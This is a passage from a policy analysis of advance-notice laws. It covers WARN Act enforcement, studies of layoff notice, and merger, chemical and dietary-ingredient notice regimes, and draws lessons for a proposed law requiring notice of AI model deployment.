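Courts do reject these defenses. In a 1998 Mississippi case, a judge found that unforeseen circumstances could have justified shorter notice, but the employer had given no notice and no explanation. The judge still halved the award because the employer had acted in good faith.

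### Who counts as the employer

When a company has layers of ownership, it can be hard to tell which business must give notice. The Labor Department's regulations list five factors for deciding whether two businesses are a single employer: common ownership, shared directors or officers, actual control, common personnel policies, and operations that depend on each other. The GAO found that courts had combined these factors with other tests in different ways, so similar companies could get different rulings.

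In October 2019 a foreman in West Virginia told the coal miner Jules Gautier that his mine had shut down. Gautier worked for one company and was paid by another. None of the five related companies had enough employees to owe notice by itself, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), but a jury treated them as one employer. One miner had testified that he did not know which company employed him because "the company changed names so many times". In *Jules Gautier v. Tams Management, Inc* (Diaz, 2026), a unanimous appeals court upheld the verdict more than six years after the mine closed.

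Workers at Bayou Steel in Louisiana sued Black Diamond, the private equity firm that owned the plant through a subsidiary, and lost. Bayou Steel had dismissed 300 workers in September 2019 and filed for bankruptcy the next day. Its head of human resources had drafted a notice with a lawful date in November, but changed the date to September 30 after lenders demanded more than $40 million. At trial, nobody could establish who had ordered the closing. The directors from Black Diamond denied that the board had made the decision, one independent director attributed it to company officers, and another gave inconsistent accounts.

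In *Fleming v. Black Diamond Capital Management L.L.C.* (2026), the Fifth Circuit majority held that the workers had to prove the owner specifically directed the closing, and that the trial judge had reasonably found they hadn't proved it. The majority acknowledged that the owner "might be the likeliest culprit". Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, arguing that this approach makes it nearly impossible for workers to win unless the guilty party confesses.

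AI developers also have subsidiaries and investors. A deployment law could prevent much of this argument by requiring each developer to register the company responsible for notices before it plans any release.

### What a lawsuit costs and yields

On December 28, 2001, the National Machinery Company closed its plant in Tiffin, Ohio, and most of its 549 employees had no warning. Some read about it in the newspaper. Three employees sued the next September, asking for at least $4,000 per worker. By then the old company was a shell, and its former owners had bought the plant's assets through a new company that did not take on the old one's debts. The investment firm that had been the old company's majority owner argued that it was not the employer because it did not make business decisions for the plant.

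Nearly three years after the closing, the workers' lawyers settled with that firm for $375 per worker before tax, less than a tenth of what they had asked for. According to The Blade's *Tiffin workers discover limits of WARN Act* (2007), 74 former employees wrote to the judge to object. The judge called the sum a "pittance" and told them, "That statute has proven to be no protection to you," but he approved the settlement as the best they could get.

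The same newspaper examined 226 WARN lawsuits filed in federal courts since 1989. Judges had thrown out more than half, usually because of an exception or other limit in the Act, according to *WARN Act riddled with loopholes*, a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. Many cases settle instead, so the dismissals do not show how often workers get some money.

Even workers who win in court may have trouble collecting. In January 2024, workers from Bristol Compressors, a Virginia manufacturer that closed in 2018, won a judgment of about $2.4 million for severance benefits that the court tied to the missing notice (Maatman, Riley and Brown, 2024, *Virginia Federal Court Authorizes $2.4 Million Award For ERISA Severance Plan Benefits*). They then tried to hold a private equity firm responsible for the judgment. They had voluntarily dropped that firm from the original lawsuit,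 and in May 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not pursue it (Maatman, Bjork and Romadin, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Closes Door On Third Party ERISA And WARN Act Class-Wide Liability*).

If the employer is bankrupt, WARN claims compete with its other debts. Bloomberg Government explains that claims from workers dismissed before the bankruptcy filing have priority up to a cap. Claims from workers dismissed afterward usually come ahead of most other debts, but the company may have too little left to pay even these in full.

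After Hall's ruling, the Teamsters indicated that they would appeal, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's *Court Affirms WARN Act Claim Disallowance Against Yellow Corporation* (2026). A $17.2 million settlement followed. Carrier Atlas, a trucking industry site, reports that three years after former drivers lost their jobs, the settlement gives them five days of back pay under federal law, along with their unused vacation and sick leave.

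These cases involve companies in financial trouble, which are the most likely to have run out of money. Solvent employers have more to lose from a lawsuit and more reason to settle early, and such settlements rarely make the news.

A rough calculation suggests that p may be small. The GAO found 68 reported court decisions that discussed the Act in detail, nearly all from 1998 to 2002, or about 14 a year. In 2001 alone, employers gave no notice for 1,257 events that appeared covered. If each decision had concerned a different employer and the workers had always won, about 1 percent of employers that gave no notice would have paid. Settlements and unreported judgments raise the true figure by an unknown amount. They would have to raise it about tenfold to reach the 10 percent break-even point calculated earlier for an employer whose notice costs a tenth of wages. If p is below 10 percent, the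 many employers that do give notice must have other reasons, such as reputation, caution or a notice cost close to zero.

Congress has considered making enforcement less dependent on workers. The Congressional Research Service (2008) describes a bill that would have let the Secretary of Labor investigate complaints and try to resolve them. The House of Representatives passed the bill in October 2007, but it never became law.

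### What New Jersey changed

States can choose means of enforcement other than lawsuits by workers. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, a court in Maryland held that the state's notice law gives workers no right to sue. Workers there have to rely on the state to enforce it.

Since April 2023, New Jersey has required employers to pay severance in mass layoffs and closings even when they give proper notice. Previously, they owed it only when they didn't. An employer with at least 100 workers that dismisses 50 or more in the state in such a layoff or closing must give 90 days' notice and pay each of them a week's wages for every full year of service. If the notice is short, it owes each of them another four weeks' pay.

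Before the change, a worker with ten years of service who earned $1,000 a week would have received $10,000 from an employer that gave no notice and nothing from one that complied. Now the same worker receives $10,000 if the employer complies and $14,000 if the notice is short. This worker no longer has to prove a violation to get most of the money. But the part of the payment that depends on notice has fallen from $10,000 to $4,000, so the state penalty gives employers less reason than before to warn long-serving staff. For a worker with one year of service, that part has risen from $1,000 to $4,000.

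The change also bars New Jersey workers from waiving this severance without approval from the state labor commissioner or a court, so an employer that wants a release from other claims has to offer something more.

It is unknown whether notice became more common in New Jersey. Fallick and colleagues found the state's data too noisy to draw a conclusion about the longer notice period. In *WARNing* (2025), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reports that the median notice filed in New Jersey was 92 days, the longest of any state, compared with 28 days in Mississippi. This suggests that employers that file there follow the 90-day rule, but it does not separate the effects of the severance requirement and the longer notice period.

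### Recent counts of notice length

States publish the notices they receive, so researchers can measure how far ahead of layoffs recent notices came. Revelio Labs found that notice periods in 2023 and 2024 clustered at exactly 60 days and at zero days, where the notice and the layoff had the same date. More than 60 percent of the notices in 2024 came at least 60 days ahead. In 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses with little warning, the share was 13 percent.

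*How much notice did workers actually get?* (2026), which the data service WARN Feed updates daily, covers layoff notices from 48 states. As of late September 2026, it had 31,632 notices with usable dates going back to 1988. Of these, 49 percent gave less than 60 days, including 2,020 that gave none. The share below 60 days fell from 60.5 percent for notices from 2023 to 47.3 percent for 2024 and 40.9 percent for 2025.

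A short notice does not prove that an employer broke the law. WARN Feed notes that the Act may not have covered the layoff, or that an exception may have applied. Revelio Labs attributes the peak at zero days mainly to the exceptions, but it did not check whether each employer qualified for one. Any notice under 60 days counts as short, whether it is the 53 days Boeing gave 5,798 workers in Washington State in 2020 or the two days U.S. Steel gave 3,765 workers in Indiana.

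In several states the published date is the day the notice reached the state office, which can be days or weeks after workers received it. In Morra's sample, 29 percent of notices were too short when measured from the date on the letter, and 54 percent when measured from the date the state received it. The 40.9 percent for 2025 lies between the two, so it may reflect delays in mail and processing as much as late notice from employers. WARN Feed also leaves out 12,212 records in which the layoff came before the notice. Some are probably typing errors, but others may be notices that employers filed after the layoff, and omitting those could make notice periods look longer than they were.

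Among employers that file notices, the recent figures show no clear improvement over the 68 percent that the GAO found on time in 2001. These figures can't be used to estimate how many employers file nothing. The GAO could estimate that only because BLS had its own list of layoffs, from a program it ended in 2013.

A regulator enforcing an AI notice law would need a similar list. It could compile one for public releases from company announcements and app stores, but those sources would not cover internal deployment.

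## What workers and forecasters gain from layoff notice

Americans who get at least 30 days' written notice of a layoff do somewhat better afterward than those who get less. In the survey data that Malik and Rabier used to study state notice laws, 85.2 percent of them spent time out of work, compared with 89.3 percent of the others. They were also earning more when surveyed. But employers do not give notice at random. In the states that adopted notice laws, workers who received notice had spent an average of 6.8 years with their employer and earned $1,026 a week, compared with 5.5 years and $886 for all displaced workers in those states. Well-paid workers may find new jobs quickly even without notice.

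Researchers can adjust for pay and length of service, but not for things the survey leaves out. An employer might give extra time to people it expects to struggle, which would make notice look less useful than it is. A well-run firm might give proper notice and also have staff whom other companies want to hire, which would make notice look more useful than it is. To avoid these biases, researchers look for workers who received longer notice for a reason unrelated to their prospects, such as workers in Sweden who got it because they had turned 55.

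### Sweden's age-55 rule

Swedish law entitles workers to one to six months' notice, depending on how long they have worked for the employer. Many collective agreements for private-sector white-collar staff add another six months for workers over 55 with at least ten years' service. Workers laid off two months before and two months after turning 55 are much alike except in the notice they can claim.

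Cederlöf and colleagues, whose model of notice appeared earlier, applied this idea to layoffs from 2005 to 2016, using what economists call a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one line to the outcomes of workers aged 52 to 55 and another to those of workers aged 55 to 58, and took the gap between the lines at 55 as the effect of the longer entitlement. This method would fail if employers rushed to dismiss people just before their 55th birthday, but the number of notified workers did not jump at 55, and the two groups had earned about the same for four years beforehand.

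Workers just under 55 received 6.7 months' notice on average, and those just over 55 received about 2.6 months more. The increase fell short of six months partly because many workers over 55 did not qualify. Employers also bought out some of the notice, and average severance rose by 17,000 kronor, or 53 percent of a month's wage. Fitting curves instead of straight lines reduces the 2.6-month estimate by about a month, which Cederlöf and colleagues attribute to errors in the recorded notice dates.

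The older group stayed with the old employer 1.3 months longer but started new jobs no later than the younger group, so nearly all of the extra employment replaced time without work. More generous unemployment benefits, by contrast, tend to delay the next job. The older group's new jobs also paid better. Workers just over 55 took a pay cut of 6.1 percent when they moved, compared with 9.3 percent for those just under 55.

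Over the first two calendar years after notice, the longer entitlement was worth 1.6 months' pay per worker. Less time without work accounted for 59 percent of this, larger severance for 27 percent, and higher wages in the new job for 14 percent. The gain did not last beyond those two years, because the younger group's wages caught up within 24 months.

### Time compared with money

The age rule gave workers both more notice and more severance, so the figures above combine the effects of both. Cederlöf and colleagues separated these effects with a second comparison. Swedish unions negotiate on behalf of everyone in a layoff, and workers under 55 received more severance when a larger share of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55. Their severance therefore varied for reasons other than their own age.

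An extra month of notice cut the time without work by an estimated 0.6 months over two years and raised the wage in the next job by an estimated 1.7 percent. Severance worth about a month's salary instead lengthened the time without work by 1.5 months and had no detectable effect on wages.

The likely explanation is that people search more effectively while they still have a job. In Sweden's labor force survey, about 10 percent of employed people were actively looking for another job in normal times, and the share rose to around 30 percent once they received individual notice. For the same amount of searching, employed people found jobs at a rate 12 to 29 percent higher than unemployed people, depending on the method. Workers with longer notice contacted the public employment service less often than those with shorter notice, but found better-paid jobs just as quickly.

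The 1.7 percent may be more than a typical worker would gain. Workers who expected little benefit from searching on the job were more likely to take severance instead of notice, so the estimate mostly reflects workers who had the most use for notice.

### What the notice cost

Cederlöf and colleagues measured the loss of output by comparing firms that had laid off similar shares of their staff but had to keep the notified workers on for different lengths of time. These differences came from the workers' ages and years of service, and from a Swedish rule that the newest staff must go first. Revenue per worker fell more at firms where notified workers stayed longer. The researchers estimated that a worker's productivity fell by 28 to 46 percent after notice, with an average estimate of 37 percent. These estimates rest on stronger assumptions than the age comparison, since firms with many long-serving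 staff may differ in other ways.

Longer notice also delayed some layoffs, which kept workers from moving to other jobs. Cederlöf and colleagues put this cost at 0.29 of a month's earnings for each month of delay. They got the figure by comparing the most senior workers in one layoff with the least senior in another that followed three to six months later at the same workplace. The whole calculation, in months of earnings per notified worker, is:

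| | Months of earnings |
|---|---|
| Less time without work and higher wages | +1.16 |
| Lower output during notice (0.37 × 1.32 months) | −0.49 |
| Delayed layoffs (0.29 × 1.32 months) | −0.38 |
| Net effect on production | +0.29 |

The first line is lower than 1.6 because it leaves out severance, which only moves money from the employer to the worker. The net gain is about 0.3 months with a standard error of 0.35, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 months to a gain of one month. Cederlöf and colleagues conclude that the gains "seem to outweigh the losses". That is more likely than not, but the evidence that workers benefited is much stronger than the evidence that the economy did. Public finances probably gained too, by about 0.4 of a month's wage per worker from higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits, though this estimate also has a wide margin of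 error.

These results are hard to apply directly to the WARN Act. The Swedish workers' notice rose from about seven months to nine, whereas American workers go from none to two months when their employer starts complying. The first weeks of warning may be worth more than the eighth month, because workers without notice have no chance to search before losing their jobs. The Swedish workers were also white-collar staff in their fifties, and those with long service may have had more to lose than most from a hurried search. The study excluded bankruptcies, and its calculation omits any effect on hiring. Employers may hire fewer people if they cannot offset the cost of notice by paying lower wages.

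### What state laws did in the United States

Malik and Rabier studied seven states that adopted their own notice laws between 2003 and 2019, including California, New York and Iowa. They compared changes in those states with changes in states that had no such law, using a sample of 17,086 displaced workers. The laws raised workers' chance of getting at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. Malik and Rabier then used the laws to estimate how notice affected the workers who received it.

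This method uses a state law as an instrument, meaning something that affects workers' job prospects only by changing who gets notice. Suppose joblessness among displaced workers falls by 3 percentage points, compared with other states, after a state adopts a law. If only 4 in every 100 of these workers received notice because of the law, and notice explains the whole fall, it must have cut joblessness among those 4 by 75 points. If a local hiring boom caused 1 of the 3 points, that estimate is 25 points too high. An instrument that changes so few people's notice is called weak because it magnifies small errors in this way.

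Malik and Rabier ran into this problem. They first estimated that notice cut joblessness by 72 to 79 percentage points, an effect they call "implausibly large". Their F-statistic, a common measure of an instrument's strength, ranged from 1.5 to 7.4, while economists usually want at least 10.

They therefore used a method that gives more weight to workers whose notice probably depended on the law. They found that at least 30 days' notice reduced the chance of any jobless spell by 5.3 percentage points and of one lasting more than a week by 6.0 points. They summarize the effect as 4 to 7 points. It seems to have been largest, at about 9 points, for people with no education beyond high school. Malik and Rabier urge caution about that figure because so few states adopted laws. The effects for better-educated workers were smaller and could have been due to chance. Estimates of the effects on earnings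 and length of unemployment were also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The reweighted figures are close to the 4.8 and 4.9 points from a plain comparison that adjusts for pay, length of service and other recorded traits. Either employers' choices about whom to notify caused little bias, or the reweighting did not remove it. We can't tell which, because the state laws changed notice for too few people. An effect of about 5 points is at least believable, but it is modest, and most notified workers still spend some time without a job.

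The effect of the laws themselves was smaller still. Of every 1,000 displaced workers, a state law would lead about 41 more to receive notice, and about two of those 41 would avoid a jobless spell as a result. A law that covered more layoffs, or that more employers obeyed, could help many more people even if each notice did no more good than it does now.

Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, in their study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, plotted the share of workers with notice in three large states and saw no increase when each state's law widened coverage. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the survey has few displaced workers in any one state. The margins of error were wide even in these large states, and a rise of 4 points could easily go unseen. Fallick and his co-authors add that the laws extended coverage only modestly.

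Malik and Rabier pooled all seven states. In most of their analysis, they dropped layoffs that the state law probably did not cover, which makes an effect easier to find. They found the largest increase, 6.8 points, in states whose laws covered employers with fewer than 75 workers. Two of those states, Iowa and Vermont, are too small to examine separately.

### Earlier studies

Most earlier American research dealt with notice that employers gave voluntarily. The first studies used surveys from 1984 and 1986 that did not distinguish a formal letter from a rumor, and found mixed or modest effects on unemployment. According to Malik and Rabier's summary, Christopher Ruhm used a better survey in 1992 and found that written notice reduced joblessness modestly. The benefit went mainly to women, nonwhite workers and heads of household in areas of high unemployment. John Addison and Pedro Portugal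 reported that year that written notice mainly helped white-collar workers and did little for blue-collar ones. Studies of later earnings mostly found no effect.

Addison and Portugal's result looks like the opposite of the more recent finding that less-educated workers gain most. Malik and Rabier suggest that voluntary notice goes mainly to workers who already have advantages, and that a mandate extends it to workers who would otherwise get none. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also cover different decades and measure skill differently.

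Canada had notice laws well before the WARN Act. Jane Friesen found in 1997 that Canadian laws on group layoffs shortened unemployment after plant closings. Stephen Jones and Peter Kuhn matched Canadian workers to the firms that had dismissed them, which better accounts for employers' choices about whom to notify. Malik and Rabier doubt that such results apply to the United States.

*Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the American studies as finding that notice helps some workers avoid joblessness altogether but has little effect on how long others are unemployed once they lose their jobs. The studies agree on this more than on any other point, and it fits the Swedish evidence. Workers who find a job during the notice period move straight into it, and the rest are in much the same position as anyone else out of work. The paper still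 describes the causal effects of notice in the United States as little known.

### Notices as a forecasting tool

Authorities can learn from layoff notices even without contacting the workers. In *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) tested whether WARN notices help predict unemployment, using almost 75,000 notices from 33 states that covered more than 8 million workers.

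Krolikowski and Lunsford first looked at individual states month by month. When notices covered 1,000 more workers than usual, the state received about 270 more new claims for unemployment benefits the next month, and private employment grew by about 2,100 fewer jobs over the next two months. This timing matches the 60 days' notice that the WARN Act requires. In the 2008 recession, the number of workers covered by WARN notices rose sharply in October, two months before the government's main survey showed a sharp rise in layoffs. The researchers can also count a month's notices about two weeks after the month ends, while the survey appears with a two-month lag.

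To get a national figure, they had to combine states that began publishing notices in different years and still publish at different speeds. They used a dynamic factor model, which estimates the movement that all the states share and fills gaps in one state's record from the others. They then forecast the national unemployment rate for each month from 2008 to 2019 with a standard model based on how fast people lose and find jobs. For each forecast they used only notices from earlier months, and they ran the model with and without the notices:

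| Months ahead | Typical error without notices (percentage points) | Reduction in error with notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | none |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 9 | 1.03 | 5% |
| 12 | 1.33 | 5% |

In a second type of model, the notices reduced the error by 3 percent at three months and 6 percent at nine to twelve months. At twelve months, a 5 percent reduction lowers a typical error of 1.33 points to about 1.26. Many of the improvements pass only a lenient test of statistical significance, and the period includes just one recession.

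A 60-day warning helps most with forecasts nine months or more ahead because, according to Krolikowski and Lunsford, a burst of layoffs keeps affecting the labor market after it ends. In their model, unemployment keeps rising for about three years after an unexpected increase in notices.

A small improvement is still notable because the notices account for only about 2 percent of new unemployment claims. Forecasters don't need every employer to comply, as long as the notices they receive rise and fall with layoffs in general. But a worker whose employer files nothing gets no help from other employers' notices.

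The notices are also an uncertain guide to how many jobs a site will lose. Fallick, Foote and colleagues matched notices from five large states with employment records to measure how far employment at each site fell over the next six months. In their preliminary results, employment at many sites fell by much less than the employer had announced. Some employers may have found new business or canceled the layoffs, and others may have hired new workers while laying off existing ones.

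Workers can lose this advance warning in a sudden crisis. The median notice period fell to about zero days in March 2020 and stayed there through September. Using the notices still moved estimates of that spring's unemployment in the right direction, but the estimates remained far off.

### Whether state services use the time

Better forecasts help only if someone acts on them, and Krolikowski and Lunsford did not study whether officials do. Among the authorities, rapid-response units have the clearest job to do. Congress first required every state to have one in 1988 and has kept the requirement in later workforce laws. According to Washington State's *Rapid Response* page, when a notice arrives, the unit's staff contact the employer and the workers' representatives. They offer help, at the workplace or a local office, with unemployment insurance, job searches and retraining at community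 colleges.

There is little evidence on the results of rapid response. Social Policy Research Associates' *Appendix C. Literature Review and Bibliography* (2013), written for the Labor Department, found plenty of research on advance notice but relatively little on rapid response. Most of the research on rapid response consisted of case studies and advice from practitioners, with few figures to support it. The main report, the US Department of Labor's *Rapid Response under WIA* (2013), describes how states organize, deliver and pay for the service.

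The best evidence that anyone uses the notice period comes from a 1989 GAO study of four layoffs, summarized in the literature review. In each case the employer had given notice, and a committee of managers and workers organized help. All four committees opened assistance centers before the layoffs began, and three held sessions to explain the services, so help can be organized within the notice period. But the GAO chose projects far enough along to show results and did not interview the affected workers. It judged the committees by whether they provided suitable help early, so the study doesn't measure whether people found jobs any sooner.

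The review also gives several reasons the time may be wasted. Some workers do not believe that the plant will close, even after a formal notice, and avoid the services until their unemployment benefits have almost run out. The economist Randall Eberts suggested that centers at the workplace might reduce this denial. The GAO also reported in 2002 that the formula for dividing federal funds among states relied on past data and produced large swings from year to year, so a state might know of a big layoff in advance but lack the budget to respond. As Morra found, many notices also reach the state late.

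Notice rarely lets a state prevent a layoff. Thomas Croft, who wrote a guide to the subject for rapid-response staff, found that once a company announces a closing, "the decision is usually final and irreversible." States that want to save jobs therefore try to identify struggling firms earlier, through contacts with unions, local officials and chambers of commerce or from signs such as falling sales and canceled overtime. In a survey by Social Policy Research Associates, 18 states said they always tried to prevent layoffs and 14 said they sometimes did.

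### What carries over to AI

A layoff notice helps workers because it prompts a specific action. Workers learn that their job will end and roughly when. They already know how to look for another one and can start that day without anything more from the employer. An AI notice would need to prompt an equally specific action, and a model's name and release date would seldom be enough.

If an employer tells its translators that it will replace 20 of their jobs with an AI system in March, they can start looking for other work before then, as the Swedish workers did. If it announces only that it is adopting AI tools, they cannot tell whether to leave, and many will reasonably wait because searching takes time and effort.

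A regulator might act by running safety tests. If the tests took three weeks and the developer needed two more to fix any problems, the regulator would need access to the model at least five weeks before release, with staff free to start at once. A hospital's security team would need to know what kind of attack the model makes easier before deciding which systems to protect first.

Croft's point about closings also applies to AI notices. A notice meant to let others prepare can come after the developer has settled on a date, but one meant to change the safeguards or postpone the release has to come before the developer has promised the model to customers and investors.

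The forecasting results apply least well to the release of frontier models. Krolikowski and Lunsford had tens of thousands of notices, each with a date and a number of workers, and could compare them with official unemployment figures. A few developers releasing a handful of major models a year would never produce a comparable record. Employers that replace staff with AI might produce one if all their notices gave the date and the number of jobs affected.

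## What regulators do with advance notice of mergers, chemicals and food ingredients

A state office that receives a layoff notice can help the workers but cannot stop the layoff. Three other US laws require companies to notify federal agencies with more power before they complete a large merger, make a new chemical or sell a new ingredient in a dietary supplement. All three laws impose a waiting period and make it illegal to go ahead without notice. The merger agencies regularly use the notices to stop or change deals. The chemical agency misses most of its deadlines, and the food agency believes companies never sent most of the notices the law required.

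### Mergers

Before 1976, companies that expected antitrust trouble often merged quietly and combined their operations before the government could object. Courts then found it hard to separate them. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in a market, the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court, according to Stapp's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019). Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) time to review large mergers before they close.

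Whether companies must report a merger depends mainly on the value of the deal. The basic threshold rose to $126.4 million in February 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The buyer and the seller usually each file a form describing the deal and their businesses, then wait 30 days. Within that time, either agency can make a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then can't close until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. If the request comes on day 30 and they need four months to comply, the deal waits about six months. The agency still has to go to court to block the deal, and if it does nothing, the companies may merge.

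In fiscal year 2025, the agencies could have sent a second request in 1,944 deals. They opened an initial investigation in 189 of these and sent a second request in 41, or 2.1 percent of the 1,944. That share has stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 percent for ten years. None of the 61 deals below $150 million got a second request, compared with 4 of the 19 above $10 billion.

The agencies acted against 18 mergers that year, and companies had reported 16 of them through the notice system. The companies abandoned four deals before any lawsuit and settled or restructured nine, and the agencies sued over the other five. In one of those cases, a court stopped the medical device maker Edwards from buying JenaValve, the only other company running clinical trials of a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition.

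### What happened when smaller mergers became exempt

In 2001, Congress raised the merger filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change to test the effect of advance notice. Among the newly exempt deals, notifications fell from an average of 1,732 a year to 5, and investigations fell from 160 to 12 (Wollmann, *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, 2018).

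If notice had been discouraging competitors from merging, competitor mergers among the newly exempt deals should have increased after 2001 more than mergers between companies in different industries or larger deals that still required notice. Wollmann compared all these groups from 1994 to 2011. Newly exempt and larger mergers both fell in number after 2001, but there were about 324 more newly exempt competitor mergers a year than the other groups' trends implied. The result changed little when Wollmann left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

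Notice had therefore influenced which mergers companies attempted, as well as which ones the agencies caught. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, a later paper by Wollmann, calls this deterrence "orders-of-magnitude more important" than enforcement. The deterrence depends on a separate law against anticompetitive mergers, which the agencies can enforce in court. If an AI regulator received notices but had no legal standard to apply to them, notice would deter few developers, because they would have little to fear from giving it.

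Stapp accepts that the threshold affected merger activity but argues that Wollmann did not show harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are often much broader than a real market. In 52 of 80 cartel cases that Stapp cites from other research, the industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the affected market. The agencies also blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after, too few to show whether blocking became less common. Wollmann had acknowledged that the study could not establish whether the higher threshold did more harm than good.

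A second study, Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, looks for harm directly in kidney dialysis. Patients need treatment several times a week, so clinics compete locally, and a market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, around half of which required notice. Where a reported purchase would have created a highly concentrated market, the FTC forced a sale to another owner in up to about 90 percent of cases. For purchases exempt from notice, the rate was close to zero, even when one company ended up with a monopoly.

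After the exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and their hospitalization rates rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies about $10 million. The benefit figure depends on a model of how clinics compete and on the dollar value placed on a year of life, and the cost figure leaves out what companies would have spent on filing. Moderate errors in either figure would still leave the benefits larger than the cost.

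Hospitals show a different pattern. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) studied 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016 and found that prices rose by about 5 percent on average, with no evidence of larger increases after mergers that companies had not reported. The paper suggests that insurers, which pay the hospitals, may have alerted the agencies. It covers only mergers that went through, so it would miss any that notice had deterred. Still, the two findings are consistent if notice matters most where nobody else will tell the regulator. On that reading, notice would matter more for internal use of an AI model, which resembles the sale of a small clinic, than for a public release, which others could report as they could a hospital merger.

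### Deals priced just below the threshold

Companies can also avoid giving notice by keeping a deal's stated value below the threshold that triggers review. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below that threshold.

A cluster of prices doesn't prove avoidance, because companies like round numbers. In Wollmann's data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, while each nearby $100,000 range had between 5 and 10. But other evidence makes coincidence unlikely. The government now adjusts the threshold every year, usually to a figure that isn't round. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary by Kepler and colleagues of their work on deals from 2001 to 2019, reports that the cluster moved with the threshold each year. It did not appear just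 below the following year's threshold, or among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt at any price.

The Act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to escape notice, but contract terms can leave that value open to judgment. Deals in the cluster more often included earnouts, which are later payments tied to the business's performance, so the buyer has to estimate their value. Buyers also paid a lower price and compensated the sellers in other ways, such as keeping the chief executive on or extending the directors' insurance. Afterward, the buyers' and their competitors' profit margins and product prices rose. According to the abstract of *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* on Stanford's website, similar deals that went through review had no such effect.

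Exempt companies also have a reason to say less in public about their mergers. Lawyers warn clients that announcing an unreported deal can bring it to the agencies' attention. Wollmann found that after 2001, mergers with undisclosed prices increased by nearly 50 percent relative to those with published prices. A threshold can reduce what a regulator learns from the news as well as from notices. An AI law triggered by the computing power used in training would give some developers a similar reason to stay just below the threshold and say less about how they trained their models.

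### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start when that period ended unless the EPA had acted to restrict the chemical. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) explains that the notice had to describe the chemical, its production and uses, and people's likely exposure to it. The company also had to submit any safety data it had, but the law did not generally require it to run tests.

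Most companies that notified the EPA of a chemical ran no health or safety tests on it. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005) reports the EPA's estimate that only about 15 percent of notices included such test data. The rule may have discouraged testing, because a company could avoid having to disclose bad results by not running tests. An AI notice rule that required only existing test results would create the same incentive not to test.

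When the EPA had no data on a chemical's toxicity, it predicted the toxicity from substances with a similar molecular structure. It considered the predictions useful for screening and believed they raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, though it had done only limited checks. GAO concluded that the EPA's reviews gave "limited assurance" of identifying risks before a chemical went on sale.

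The notice could also become outdated, because a company could later make much more of the chemical, or sell it for other uses, without telling the EPA unless the agency had issued a special rule for that chemical. About 95 percent of notices contained information that companies claimed as confidential, which the EPA generally could not share with state governments. Some state officials wanted the information so that they could warn emergency crews about highly toxic substances at local plants.

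In 2016, Congress turned this notice duty into an approval system. A company now can't make a new chemical until the EPA has formally determined what risk it poses. The EPA must issue an order, which may restrict how the company makes or uses the chemical, unless it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

EPA typically finished less than 10 percent of the new chemical reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022 within the 90 days, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). An industry association says reviews can take a year or longer, as reported in Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

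The number of notices alone doesn't explain the delays. In fiscal year 2024, the EPA received 192 new-chemical notices and 242 requests for exemption from some of the notice requirements. The merger agencies received notice of 2,031 deals that year and had a third as long as the EPA for their first review. But they could let 97 percent of deals proceed without a second request, while the EPA has to reach a decision on every new chemical through a 13-step process.

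The EPA and its auditors disagree about the main cause of late reviews. The agency blames a shortage of money and staff, and its inspector general found in 2023 that it had too few people to finish reviews on time. GAO has also criticized the EPA's workforce planning, and in 2025 found that the new-chemicals division did not follow 7 of 13 recommended management practices. For example, the division's draft plan set a goal of faster reviews but did not consistently identify the resources needed to meet it. Both explanations are plausible, and neither supports the idea that a legal duty to decide is enough to produce decisions on time.

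### New dietary ingredients

A company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 75 days before it sells a dietary supplement with a new ingredient. An ingredient is new if nobody marketed it in the United States before October 15, 1994, though the law exempts ingredients that people already eat in the same chemical form. The notice must include the company's evidence that the product can reasonably be expected to be safe.

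The industry group AHPA notes in *Rate of NDI notifications reported by FDA unexpectedly drops* that the FDA neither approves nor disapproves these notices. The agency replies with a letter, which may object that the evidence is weak or incomplete. The law has no equivalent of a second request, so the company may start selling after 75 days even if the agency still has questions. The FDA has to take separate action to remove an unsafe product. According to AgencyIQ's *The FDA tried to call the dietary supplement industry's bluff*, some ingredients are on the market even though the FDA rejected their notices.

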